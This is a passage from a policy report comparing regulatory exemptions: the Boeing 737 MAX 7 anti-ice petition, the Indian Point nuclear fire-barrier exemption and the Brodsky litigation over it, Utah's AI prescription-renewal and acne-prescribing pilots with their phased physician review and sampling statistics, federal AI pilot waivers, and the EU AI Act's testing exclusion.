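Refusing an exemption also does less harm before an aircraft is approved. Grounding the MAX would have stranded passengers and airlines immediately, whereas delaying the MAX 7 mainly hurt Boeing and the airlines waiting for it. The FAA also has the most influence over a manufacturer that cannot yet sell its product. Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024), who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, made this point when she wrote to the agency that an exemption would "only lessen Boeing's incentive" to put safety ahead of short-term profit.

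However, the FAA let Boeing keep building new MAX 8s and MAX 9s with the faulty system, because it had approved those models before anyone noticed the fault. The Spokesman-Review calculated that nearly 2,000 MAX airplanes could be in service by mid-2026. Someone boarding a new MAX 8 in 2025 depended on the same procedure that critics considered unacceptable for the MAX 7. The risk to passengers does not justify treating the two models differently, though the cost of stopping production may.

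### How long a temporary exemption lasts

Boeing's history with the 767 gave critics a reason to doubt the end date. In 2012 Boeing asked the FAA to excuse the 767 from new rules on separating wires that might ignite fuel vapor, and the agency gave it three years. In 2014 Boeing got an extension to 2019, when it expected to stop building commercial 767s. In 2017 it was still selling the freighter and asked for another extension, to the end of 2027. The FAA granted it over a written objection from Dostert, who still worked at the agency. According to Broderick, Boeing had forecast about 11 freighters a year but delivered 94 between 2019 and 2023, or nearly 19 a year. Boeing had meanwhile designed a compliant tanker version, which it built on the same production line.

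Something similar had happened with engine inlets on older 737s. In 2018 a broken fan blade on a Southwest Airlines flight destroyed the engine's cowling, and debris broke a window and killed a passenger. In 2021 Boeing requested seven years to make improvements, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received; The Boeing Company* (2021). The FAA granted an exemption that required Boeing to develop modifications, and in December 2023 it proposed a deadline in mid-2028, ten years after the death. These cases make Boeing's date for fixing the MAX 7 a weak reason for accepting the risk, though they do not show that Boeing would have missed it.

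### Withdrawal and redesign

Some FAA staff also had doubts. Broderick reported that one manager who had signed off on other MAX exemptions opposed this one, although a single expert's opposition could not decide the matter. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The panel was unrelated to the anti-ice system, but Duckworth cited the accident in her letter as a reason to distrust Boeing's promises.

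Boeing withdrew the petition on January 29, five days after the date of that letter. It told FlightGlobal that it was still confident in the proposal but would "instead incorporate an engineering solution" before certification. The withdrawal left no decision for other manufacturers to cite and no finding on whether a memorized procedure can ever substitute for this kind of protection.

The redesign took much longer than Boeing expected. Calhoun told Duckworth that he was "very confident" of a fix before 2026, according to The Chronicle's *Under pressure, Boeing drops request for 737 MAX 7 safety exemption*. Boeing estimated that the fix would take one year, and in July 2024 it announced that it had chosen a design (FlightGlobal, 2025). A year later it dropped that design. Its new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, explained that changes around the inlet could disturb airflow into the engine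 (FlightGlobal, 2025). By November 2025 Boeing had a final design and was negotiating a test plan with the FAA, according to *Boeing Completes 737 MAX Inlet Anti-Ice Redesign* (Norris, 2025).

In July 2026 Boeing was still in the final stages of getting the fix certified, according to Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (2026). An exemption would have run out on May 31, so on this timetable Boeing would have needed an extension. The delay also suggests that the incentives Duckworth pointed to were only one factor. Without an exemption Boeing had a strong commercial reason to hurry, and the fix still took two and a half years, though it might have taken longer with one.

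The FAA certified the MAX 7 on August 3, 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had required the redesigned system, which prevents the inlet from overheating, along with changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts.

The safety benefit of the wait to passengers is harder to judge. Southwest, which had ordered 305 MAX 7s, could fly MAX 8s instead, but those had the same anti-ice fault. It could also keep flying older 737s, which didn't have that fault but did have engine cowlings that Boeing was still working to strengthen. The clearer gain is that the MAX 7 entered the market with a fix that Boeing can also fit to the rest of the fleet. Until airlines install it, pilots of the older MAX models still have to remember to switch off the anti-ice system.

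## Indian Point: weaker fire barriers and other protections

Entergy, which ran the Indian Point nuclear plant about 25 miles north of New York City, asked to keep a substandard fire barrier indefinitely, whereas Boeing offered its pilot procedure as a stopgap until it could fix the MAX 7. US rules required Entergy to wrap certain cables in a barrier that would withstand fire for an hour, and tests had shown that its wrap might fail in less than half that time. In September 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted 24 minutes of protection for some cables and 30 for others, mainly because it did not expect a long fire in those parts of the plant.

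Richard Brodsky, then a New York State assemblyman, and several citizens' groups fought the exemption until 2016. The courts left it in place, but one ruling led the NRC to ask for public comments, which it had not done before granting the exemption.

### What the barrier is for

Nuclear fuel gives off heat even after the reactor stops, so a plant needs working pumps, valves and power to cool it. Plants have duplicate sets of this equipment, which engineers call redundant trains. The duplicates help little if one fire can burn the cables of both trains. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged enough cables to disable many of the systems for shutting down the reactor.

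The NRC responded in 1980 with detailed fire rules for older plants, known as Appendix R. Chief Judge Preska (2011), in *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, lists the three ways in which an operator may protect one train from a fire that reaches the other:

1. Put a barrier between them that withstands fire for three hours.
2. Keep them more than 20 feet apart with nothing combustible in between, and install fire detectors and automatic suppression, such as sprinklers.
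3. Enclose one train in a barrier that withstands fire for one hour, and install detectors and automatic suppression.

Indian Point's third reactor unit had departed from these options long before 2007. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Revision to Existing Exemptions* (2007), the agency agreed in 1984 that the unit's electrical tunnels needed neither the 20-foot gap nor the one-hour barrier. The trains there were at least 12 feet apart, and the area contained little that could burn. The operator later reassessed the plant, concluded that it needed more separation, and wrapped several cable runs in Hemyc, a blanket with a one-hour rating. In 1987 the NRC accepted the wrap. It also granted an exemption for an area of cooling-water pumps that had no automatic suppression, partly because Hemyc protected a power cable there.

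NRC tests in 2005 showed that Hemyc shrank in a fire and lasted only 27 to 49 minutes. Entergy declared its wraps inoperable in June 2006. As compensatory measures, it sent staff to patrol the affected areas every hour and checked that the fire detectors worked. The patrols alone were a poor substitute for the wrap because an hourly patrol has only a 40% chance of finding a fire within 24 minutes of its start. Entergy therefore depended on the detectors to raise the alarm.

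In July 2006 Entergy asked the NRC to accept 30 minutes in both areas. In August 2007 the company found it could not guarantee 30 minutes for the cable trays in the tunnel area, and asked for 24 there instead. The NRC's fire protection staff recommended approval 11 days later.

### The underlying-purpose test

*Specific exemptions*, section 50.12 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets a two-part test. The exemption must be lawful, present no "undue risk to the public health and safety", and be consistent with the common defense and security. At least one of six listed "special circumstances" must also be present. These include excessive cost, temporary relief for an operator that has tried in good faith to comply, and a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.

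Entergy relied on a different one, that applying the rule "is not necessary to achieve the underlying purpose of the rule". Unlike aviation's requirement of an equivalent level of safety, this condition does not expressly require the alternative to be as safe as compliance, and the phrase "undue risk" leaves room for some added risk. When a federal appeals court upheld Appendix R in 1982, it described the exemptions more strictly. In a passage that Preska quotes, the court called them a "fourth alternative" for a company that can prove its own method works as well as one of the three in the rule.

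Much depends on how the NRC defines the purpose of requiring a one-hour barrier. If the purpose is to provide an hour of protection, no shorter barrier can achieve it. If it is simply to prevent a nuclear accident, almost any single requirement can look unnecessary. The NRC took a middle position and defined the purpose as keeping one train free of fire damage so that the plant can reach and maintain a safe shutdown.

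Brodsky's side argued that the required minutes were "ironclad". Preska answered that Appendix R describes a broader approach called defense in depth, which means preventing fires, quickly detecting and extinguishing those that start, and protecting the shutdown equipment from any that keep burning. This is a good reason to consider the other protections. But the third layer is for fires that get past the first two, so part of the barrier's purpose is to provide a margin in case the NRC is wrong about how fires will start and spread. The NRC's definition does not mention that margin.

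### From the expected fire to 24 minutes

The NRC first assessed the wrap. Entergy compared its installations with samples that the NRC had tested in a furnace heated along a standard temperature curve. The NRC accepted that the wrap would protect cable trays for 24 minutes, and conduits and boxes for 30 minutes, provided that Entergy added steel bands around the boxes and protected the supports.

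It then considered how much fuel a fire would have and how soon someone would put it out. The operator's fire analysis expressed the fuel in each area as a "fire severity" in minutes.

| | Electrical tunnels and adjoining cable area | Cooling-water pump area |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted protection | 24 minutes for trays, 30 for conduits and boxes | 30 minutes |
| Calculated fire severity | Less than 60 minutes | Less than 10 minutes |
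| Main fuel | Cable insulation | Pump oil and materials brought in by workers |
| Detection | Automatic | Automatic |
| Suppression | Automatic on cable trays, plus hoses and extinguishers | Hoses and extinguishers only |
| Other protection | Flame-retardant cables with asbestos jackets | Partial wall around one pump |

The argument is strongest for the pump area, where the calculated fire would burn out within 10 minutes and the wrap would last 30. The area lacked the automatic suppression that the one-hour option requires, but the fire should not get through the wrap even if nobody fights it.

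A fire severity of "less than 60 minutes" in the tunnels does not show that a 24-minute wrap is enough. The NRC addressed this by not counting the cables as fuel, because 1982 test results indicated that a fire in the area was unlikely to spread far along asbestos-jacketed cables. That is a reasonable use of test data, but the NRC did not publish a new severity figure without the cables. The 24 minutes came from the wrap's performance, and the NRC then judged that a credible fire would not last long enough to defeat it.

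When the NRC made that judgment, it named only one of the area's three fire zones, a tunnel with no fixed ignition sources. Its final finding covered all three, including the two that, by its own account, contained the trays with 24-minute wraps. One of those two also contained instrument cabinets and a power transformer.

Appendix R already required some of these protections. It allows a one-hour barrier instead of a three-hour one only if the area also has detectors and automatic suppression. Entergy would therefore have needed those systems in the tunnels even with a fully compliant wrap, so they could not also make up for the missing 36 minutes. The only protections beyond those requirements were the small amount of combustible material and the controls on work in the area.

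The challengers' expert, Ulrich Witte, had been responsible for fire safety compliance at a California nuclear plant. He called the 24-minute timeframe "entirely unrealistic", according to Judge Raggi (2013) in *Brodsky v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n*. The NRC could have answered with an estimate of how long the detectors and Entergy's firefighters would take, but its published decision contains none. Witte also objected that the NRC was weighing a low chance of fire against very serious consequences. The NRC maintained that the exemption increased neither the probability of an accident nor its consequences. That is true only if no fire outlasts the weaker wrap, because a 40-minute fire could destroy cables that a compliant barrier would have saved.

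### Limits on what workers bring in

A plant can't easily change the combustible material in its cables, but workers bring in wood, plastic, solvents and welding equipment all the time. The NRC staff was concerned about this but concluded that Entergy's procedures addressed it. The procedures let workers bring in a moderate quantity of combustible material, such as 100 pounds of treated lumber, 25 pounds of loose plastics or 5 gallons of combustible liquid. A fire protection engineer had to review anything beyond that in advance, along with any welding or other hot work, and decide whether it needed extra protection.

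The case for a 24-minute barrier depends on workers following these procedures. If a contractor leaves several drums of solvent in a tunnel, the estimate of a small fire no longer holds, but the wrap is still rated for only 24 minutes. A one-hour barrier would give the operator more time to discover and respond to such a mistake.

These limits are still easier to enforce than the pilot procedure on the 737 MAX. A pile of lumber stays in place until someone removes it, so a patrol or an NRC inspector can find it before a fire starts, while a pilot who forgets the anti-ice switch may have only minutes to notice.

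The NRC made the improvements to the wrap an express condition of the exemption. It also noted Entergy's commitment to keep its compensatory measures until it finished the improvements, which it planned to do by December 2008. By contrast, the limits on combustibles appear only as part of the basis for the decision, which cites the "stated availability" of the procedures. The NRC did not say what would happen to the exemption if Entergy relaxed those limits. Brodsky's lawyers, Kramer and Rubin (2015), add in *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellant* that the agency made no site visit for its safety evaluation and relied on Entergy's assurances.

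### Brodsky v. NRC

The public had no say before the NRC granted the exemption. New York's attorney general asked the agency to reconsider as soon as the exemption became public, and Brodsky's group petitioned for a hearing in December 2007. The NRC refused both requests. In 2009 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, dismissed the group's first case because challenges to exemptions belong in a lower court. In 2011 Preska, a judge in that lower court, ruled for the NRC on every claim.

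On appeal, the Second Circuit's *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013) upheld most of Preska's ruling. The judges held that an agency with the power to make general rules can also allow exceptions in special circumstances. The NRC did not have to hold a hearing, because the law grants one for changes to a license and an exemption is not such a change. The agency also did not have to prepare a full environmental impact statement.

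The rulings don't show that the judges thought 24 minutes was enough. Courts overturn agency decisions like this one only if they are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and Preska deferred to the NRC on nuclear safety. By the time of the appeal, the challengers had conceded that the NRC had at least a facial basis for finding no undue risk, so the appeals court had little reason to examine the fire estimates.

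The challengers won on one point. Federal environmental regulations require agencies to involve the public where practicable, and in a separate opinion Raggi found no explanation of why the NRC had not done so in the 14 months it spent on the request. The NRC argued that there had been no public controversy. Raggi replied that citizens' groups had petitioned the agency about Hemyc in 2005, and cited another court's warning about the "Catch-22" of requiring people to show controversy over something they have not heard about. She ordered the NRC to explain why it had not involved the public or take other suitable action, but did not cancel the exemption or decide how much public participation future exemptions would need.

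The NRC chose to invite comments, received 135 submissions, most of them opposed, and announced in August 2013 that the exemption would stay as it was. In its notice, *Entergy Nuclear Operations, Inc., Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit 3* (2013), the agency ruled that safety objections were beyond the scope of an environmental review, though it answered them in a separate document. The distinction was strange because the agency had found no environmental impact on the ground that a severe fire was implausible. Raggi had identified that finding as the point on which the challengers wanted a hearing. The notice also misattributed to the Second Circuit a passage Preska had written praising the NRC's "detailed evaluation."

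Many commenters raised terrorism. An attacker might bring fuel into the tunnels and delay firefighters, which would defeat two of the protections at once. The NRC replied that environmental law did not require it to consider terrorism, that separate security rules covered it, and that a severe fire in these areas was implausible however it started. The last claim is weak because an attacker would not follow Entergy's limits on combustibles.

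Preska ruled for the NRC again in February 2015, and the Second Circuit ended the case on June 2, 2016, in *Brodsky v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The judges held that Brodsky had given up the terrorism argument by leaving it out of his earlier appeal. They added that it would have failed anyway, because he had no factual support for his claim that an attacker could easily bring in fuel, and because the NRC was entitled to consider the layers of protection together. But layers protect best when they fail independently, and Brodsky's point was that an attack could make them fail together. The NRC's better answer was that guards and other security measures form another layer, designed for attacks.

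### Whether repeated exemptions hollow out a rule

Brodsky, quoted in the Sierra Club's *Victory Under Fire NRC Backs Down Indian Point Safety Exemptions* (2012), said the NRC's use of exemptions had undermined public safety and "the rule of law". Kramer and Rubin argued that the aging plant "increasingly relied on exemptions" to keep running. They cited a May 2015 transformer fire that shut down a reactor for several weeks, although the fire involved a different type of insulation.

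The plant's history gives this argument some support. In 1984 the NRC cited the low fire hazard, the asbestos-jacketed cables and the detection and suppression systems as reasons to allow less distance between the trains. In 2007 it cited the same features as reasons to allow a weaker barrier, and listed the "previously-granted exemptions" among its considerations. Entergy compared the plant with the version the NRC had approved in 1987, which already fell short of Appendix R. If each exemption becomes the starting point for the next, small reductions can add up without anyone comparing the result with the original rule. In March 2009 Entergy requested another exemption, this time to rely on actions that staff would carry out by hand (Pollock, 2009, *Request for Exemption from 10 CFR 50, Appendix R, Paragraph III.G.2*).

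The NRC argued in its defense that exemptions had been part of the fire rules from the start, and that it decided each one on the facts of a particular plant. The court that upheld Appendix R in 1982 had called the exemptions a "critical element of flexibility", because older plants differed too much in layout for every one to comply. Preska also noted that the NRC had turned down most of the requests for this reactor. Of 26 that the operator made in 1982, the agency's staff recommended granting eight and denying 16, and found the other two unnecessary. These figures are little evidence of whether the NRC kept track of the combined effect of the requests it did approve.

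NRC official Mike Franovich has since criticized the practice for a different reason. Discussing a 2026 proposal to rewrite the licensing rules, he called regulating by exemptions "inherently inefficient", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. New rules would at least apply to every operator and go through public comment, but they could also turn past exemptions into the general standard.

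Indian Point no longer needs the exemption to produce power, and a decommissioning company had taken over the plant by December 2023. Future applicants may face less public scrutiny than Entergy did. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*, since April 29, 2026 the NRC has been able to grant exemptions from fire protection requirements without an environmental assessment. The agency reasons that such exemptions do not significantly affect the environment, which Brodsky had disputed. His one successful claim had concerned the environmental assessment.

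## AI prescribing in Utah and pilots in US federal agencies

Utah suspends its rules for AI companies for a year at a time, whereas Entergy's exemption had no end date. The state uses these trials to learn whether the rules should change. Around the start of 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to process prescription renewals in Utah. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health launched an app there that prescribes acne treatments to new patients. In both trials, physicians check every prescription at first and a smaller share later. An April 2025 White House memorandum lets federal agencies try out their own AI in a similar way.

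### How Utah suspends a rule

Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that allows a company to use AI despite a law or rule that would otherwise prevent it. The head of the agency that enforces the law or rule must also sign. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

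Every agreement must set out the limits on the trial, the safeguards, the relief from the law, what the company must tell consumers and what it must report. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office must audit the company regularly and may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The company must still obey every law that the agreement does not expressly waive or modify.

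Under Utah's law, an applicant must show potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks, a plan to monitor and reduce those risks, and a trial of suitably limited scale, scope and duration. It does not have to prove that its AI is as safe as the licensed professional it replaces. This test is much weaker than the one FMCSA applied to truck beacons, and closer to the one for the demonstration exemption that NHTSA first gave Zoox. The law makes deployment controls part of the case for relief because nobody can yet compare the product's safety with the safety that compliance would provide.

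The act also provides for a "joint interpretation agreement", in which the state clarifies how a law applies to an AI product. A company that argues a law does not apply to its product can therefore get an answer before launch, as the maker of the hybrid car did but Zoox did not.

In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office explains that most of Utah's rules predate AI and can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm they were meant to prevent. This reasoning resembles the NRC's underlying-purpose test, and it suits some rules better than others. Utah requires a licensed prescriber because a badly chosen medicine can hurt people. Software can also choose badly, so whether the rule is out of date depends on how well the software chooses medicines.

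According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants must provide a demonstration version of the product, which the office tests and red-teams (tries to make misbehave). For medical products, outside clinicians also review the proposal.

### What Doctronic may do

Doctronic and the two state bodies signed their agreement in October 2025, and the office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of about 190 common medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The AI may not start a treatment, change one or renew a prescription for a controlled substance.

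A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that shows which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. If the renewal looks appropriate, the software approves it. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it passes the patient to a physician.

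Under the original plan, a Utah-licensed physician would approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every decision after it was made. From then on, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's first phase hardly departs from the ordinary rule, since a licensed physician still approves every renewal. The departure becomes substantial once the physician starts reviewing cases after the patient has the medicine. Supervision is therefore strongest when there is the least non-compliance to excuse, though it also produces the evidence for relaxing supervision later.

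Each renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but the name does not show that a physician considered the case. The office describes this physician as accountable and tells the public that professional licensing standards are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue.

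### The medical board's objection

Doctors objected from the start. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on the profession, complained that it learned of the agreement only after the service went live. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to consider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that without this check patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

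The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of Utah's Division of Professional Licensing and AI office replied that a physician was reviewing every refill, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also criticized the board members for acting outside a public meeting.

That was a good reason not to stop the first phase. But it did not address the board's objection to refills without a clinician's judgment, which the later phases would allow. For those phases, the state relied on its power to keep Doctronic from advancing until the company had shown consistent safety.

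Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, thought the pilot deserved serious consideration. But she pointed out that there was little information about how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation after launch, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. She also worried that patients who renew a prescription without a visit lose a chance to receive preventive care.

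### How much the software needs to know

Critics also wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a blood-pressure medicine in March, but not that a blood test in April revealed kidney disease.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office answered with an equivalent-safety argument. It argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain full records would hold it to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill don't meet. Doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth doctors issue them to patients they have never met. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization.

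The office admitted that this was "not a complete defense". A doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Medical history also matters most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's patients have. The comparison with pharmacists is further weakened because an emergency refill covers a patient only until they reach their prescriber, while a Doctronic renewal replaces that contact for a time. A regulator that compares a new product with flawed everyday practice risks making the flaws part of the standard, as with FMCSA's misplaced warning triangles.

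The office also argued that full records would add little because Doctronic's list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposed requiring a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure medicine on the list, and current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so the list evidently did not exclude all such drugs.

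The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and would record why anyone declined both. The office feared that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22.1% of Utah adults. That figure overstates how many people the requirement would have excluded, because a patient without a record could have qualified under it by accepting the free appointment.

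Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. It now bars companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. It also removed the heart-rhythm medicine flecainide and the sedative butalbital from Doctronic's drug list.

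### Doctronic's first results

About three months after the launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had analyzed the cases where its software and the physicians disagreed and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office replied that the safeguards made harm to "typical users" unlikely and that hard stops prevented the software from supplying controlled substances without authorization. The second point is the better answer, at least for controlled drugs. A low risk to typical users is not very reassuring in a security test, because a person who wants a medicine improperly will look for the weakness and can tell others about it. Physicians may catch such a request while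 they approve every renewal, but they won't have that chance in the second phase.

Results for the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information on the other 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. In total, at least one physician approved 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

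The 97% figure is biased upward because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved. If they had also reviewed the approved cases, they might have questioned some of them, which would have lowered the figure. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review.

Even at 97%, about 3 of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended had neither physician's endorsement. In the second phase, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Most might have been harmless, since a physician who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a danger, but the state needs to understand these cases before it reduces physician review.

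The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would help patients who had been turned away for no good reason, but it would make the earlier results less useful, because they come from a more cautious system.

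Doctronic and the state also point to the harm from missed doses of medicine, which by one estimate contribute to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Nobody yet knows how many of those deaths faster renewals would prevent. The office acknowledged in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

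In August 2026 Doctronic was still in the first phase, which the state has made harder to leave, either by then or since. Originally Doctronic needed 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each medicine on the list. It now needs 250 for each group of medicines, and the office must still approve the move.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's departure is larger because its AI decides on a new treatment before any clinician has seen the patient, but the medicines are much milder. The app can choose from only eight topical treatments, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

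A patient fills in a medical history and scans their face from five angles. The software scores the acne, weighs the score against the patient's health details and picks a treatment. It must not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The state calls these limits "hard stops".

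| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Prescribe new acne treatments |
| Medicines | About 190 | Eight, all topical |
| Physician approval in advance | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medicine group | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Physician review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, at least weekly |
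| Final stage | 5–10% of renewals each month | At least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus problem cases |

Nolla must do more than reach the required number of patients to move to the next stage. The AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla also needs zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to its post quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the monthly sampling could begin no earlier than the end of December 2026.

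After a serious adverse event or critical failure, the service returns to full human review, and Nolla must report the incident to the state within 24 hours. The level of review therefore depends on safety incidents as well as a timetable, provided that somebody notices them.

The state also dealt better with doctors this time. Nolla met with the medical board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews. On the same day, the state announced a network of outside evaluators and pilots for pelvic-floor therapy and another refill service, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Whyte was unpersuaded, saying that AI that practices medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as humans and that he doubted it could.

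### What the reviewed cases can show

If physicians review n independent cases and find no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is roughly 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no serious error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. At any higher rate, the physicians would probably have found at least one.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
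|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

A perfect record for Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be compatible with a serious error in about 3% of cases. After 500 patients, the upper bound would be 0.6%, or about 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients, though the true rate may be far lower. The state could reasonably accept that uncertainty for a skin cream, since few errors are likely to do lasting harm, but it would be much harder to accept for flecainide. The restricted list of medicines therefore probably protects Nolla's patients more than the sampling does.

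The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future cases. If the face scan works poorly on a skin type that is rare among the first 500 patients, their results will provide little evidence of the problem. A software update can also introduce an error that could not have appeared in earlier cases.

A clean record on hard stops is even weaker evidence, because most patients never trigger one. If the AI should have turned away 5 of the first 100 patients and caught all five, the 95% upper bound on its rate of missed hard stops would be about 45%. Nolla could test hard stops more efficiently by giving the software many invented patients with a reason for exclusion, though such tests would not measure how often real patients fail to mention a pregnancy.

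The 95% agreement target has a similar problem. A system that agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases could have a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%. A disagreement over which of two suitable creams to prescribe also lowers the rate as much as mistaking a rash for acne.

Nolla had more evidence than this before it started. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in internal tests. If both figures describe the same tests, the AI could have disagreed with doctors in up to about 400 cases, and the number of dangerous disagreements matters more than the total.

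In the final stage, a 10% random sample has a one-in-ten chance of including any particular error. To bring the upper bound on the serious error rate down to 1 in 1,000, physicians would need to review about 3,000 prescriptions without finding a serious error, which would take 30,000 prescriptions at that sampling rate. Nolla's physicians also review every case involving a side effect or an escalation. This should catch many of the harms that patients notice, but a patient who has a different skin disease from the one diagnosed, and so gets a useless cream, may just stop using the app.

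### Federal agencies' own pilots

Utah can waive only its own laws. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the federal government not intervening, which Utah cannot guarantee.

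In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. The memorandum exempts limited pilots, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive practices.

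There is a reasonable case for exempting pilots from testing requirements, because an agency can learn some things about a system only by using it. The case for exempting them from oversight is weaker, because the people affected, however few, still need someone to catch the system's mistakes. Utah requires the most human review at the start of a trial, when the state knows least about the software. An agency that used the federal exemption to begin with less oversight would be doing the opposite.

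Waivers also raise a question of independence. In Utah, two state bodies decide whether a private company may depart from the rules, and neither sells the product. In a federal agency, the chief AI officer who decides on waivers works for the same agency that wants to use the system. That officer may understand the system better than an outsider would, but also has colleagues who are waiting to use it.

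## The EU AI Act: testing exemptions and alternative means of compliance

The European Union's AI Act sets out when a developer may do less than its usual rules require or meet them in another way. It gives no official a general power to waive its safety requirements, whereas a US agency's chief AI officer can waive required practices for the agency's own systems. Developers can test AI privately before release without complying with most of the Act. Once a developer offers a product in the EU, having only a few customers there rarely changes which rules apply. Restricting access may still help the developer comply and may reduce a fine.

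The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It treats AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, separately from general-purpose AI models, which developers can build into many different systems. The latest amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

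### Testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the developer places the system or model on the market or puts the system into service. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* defines both terms. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even for free. Putting into service applies only to systems and includes a developer's own use of a system for its intended purpose.

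This is a non-applicability argument written into law, although other laws still apply to the tests. The exclusion is practical, since nobody can document the accuracy of a system that is still changing. It also rests on the assumption that few outsiders will encounter a system in a laboratory, which is less convincing for AI agents that can reach the internet during a test. Under Recital 25 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the developer must still comply once it releases a system that came out of the research.

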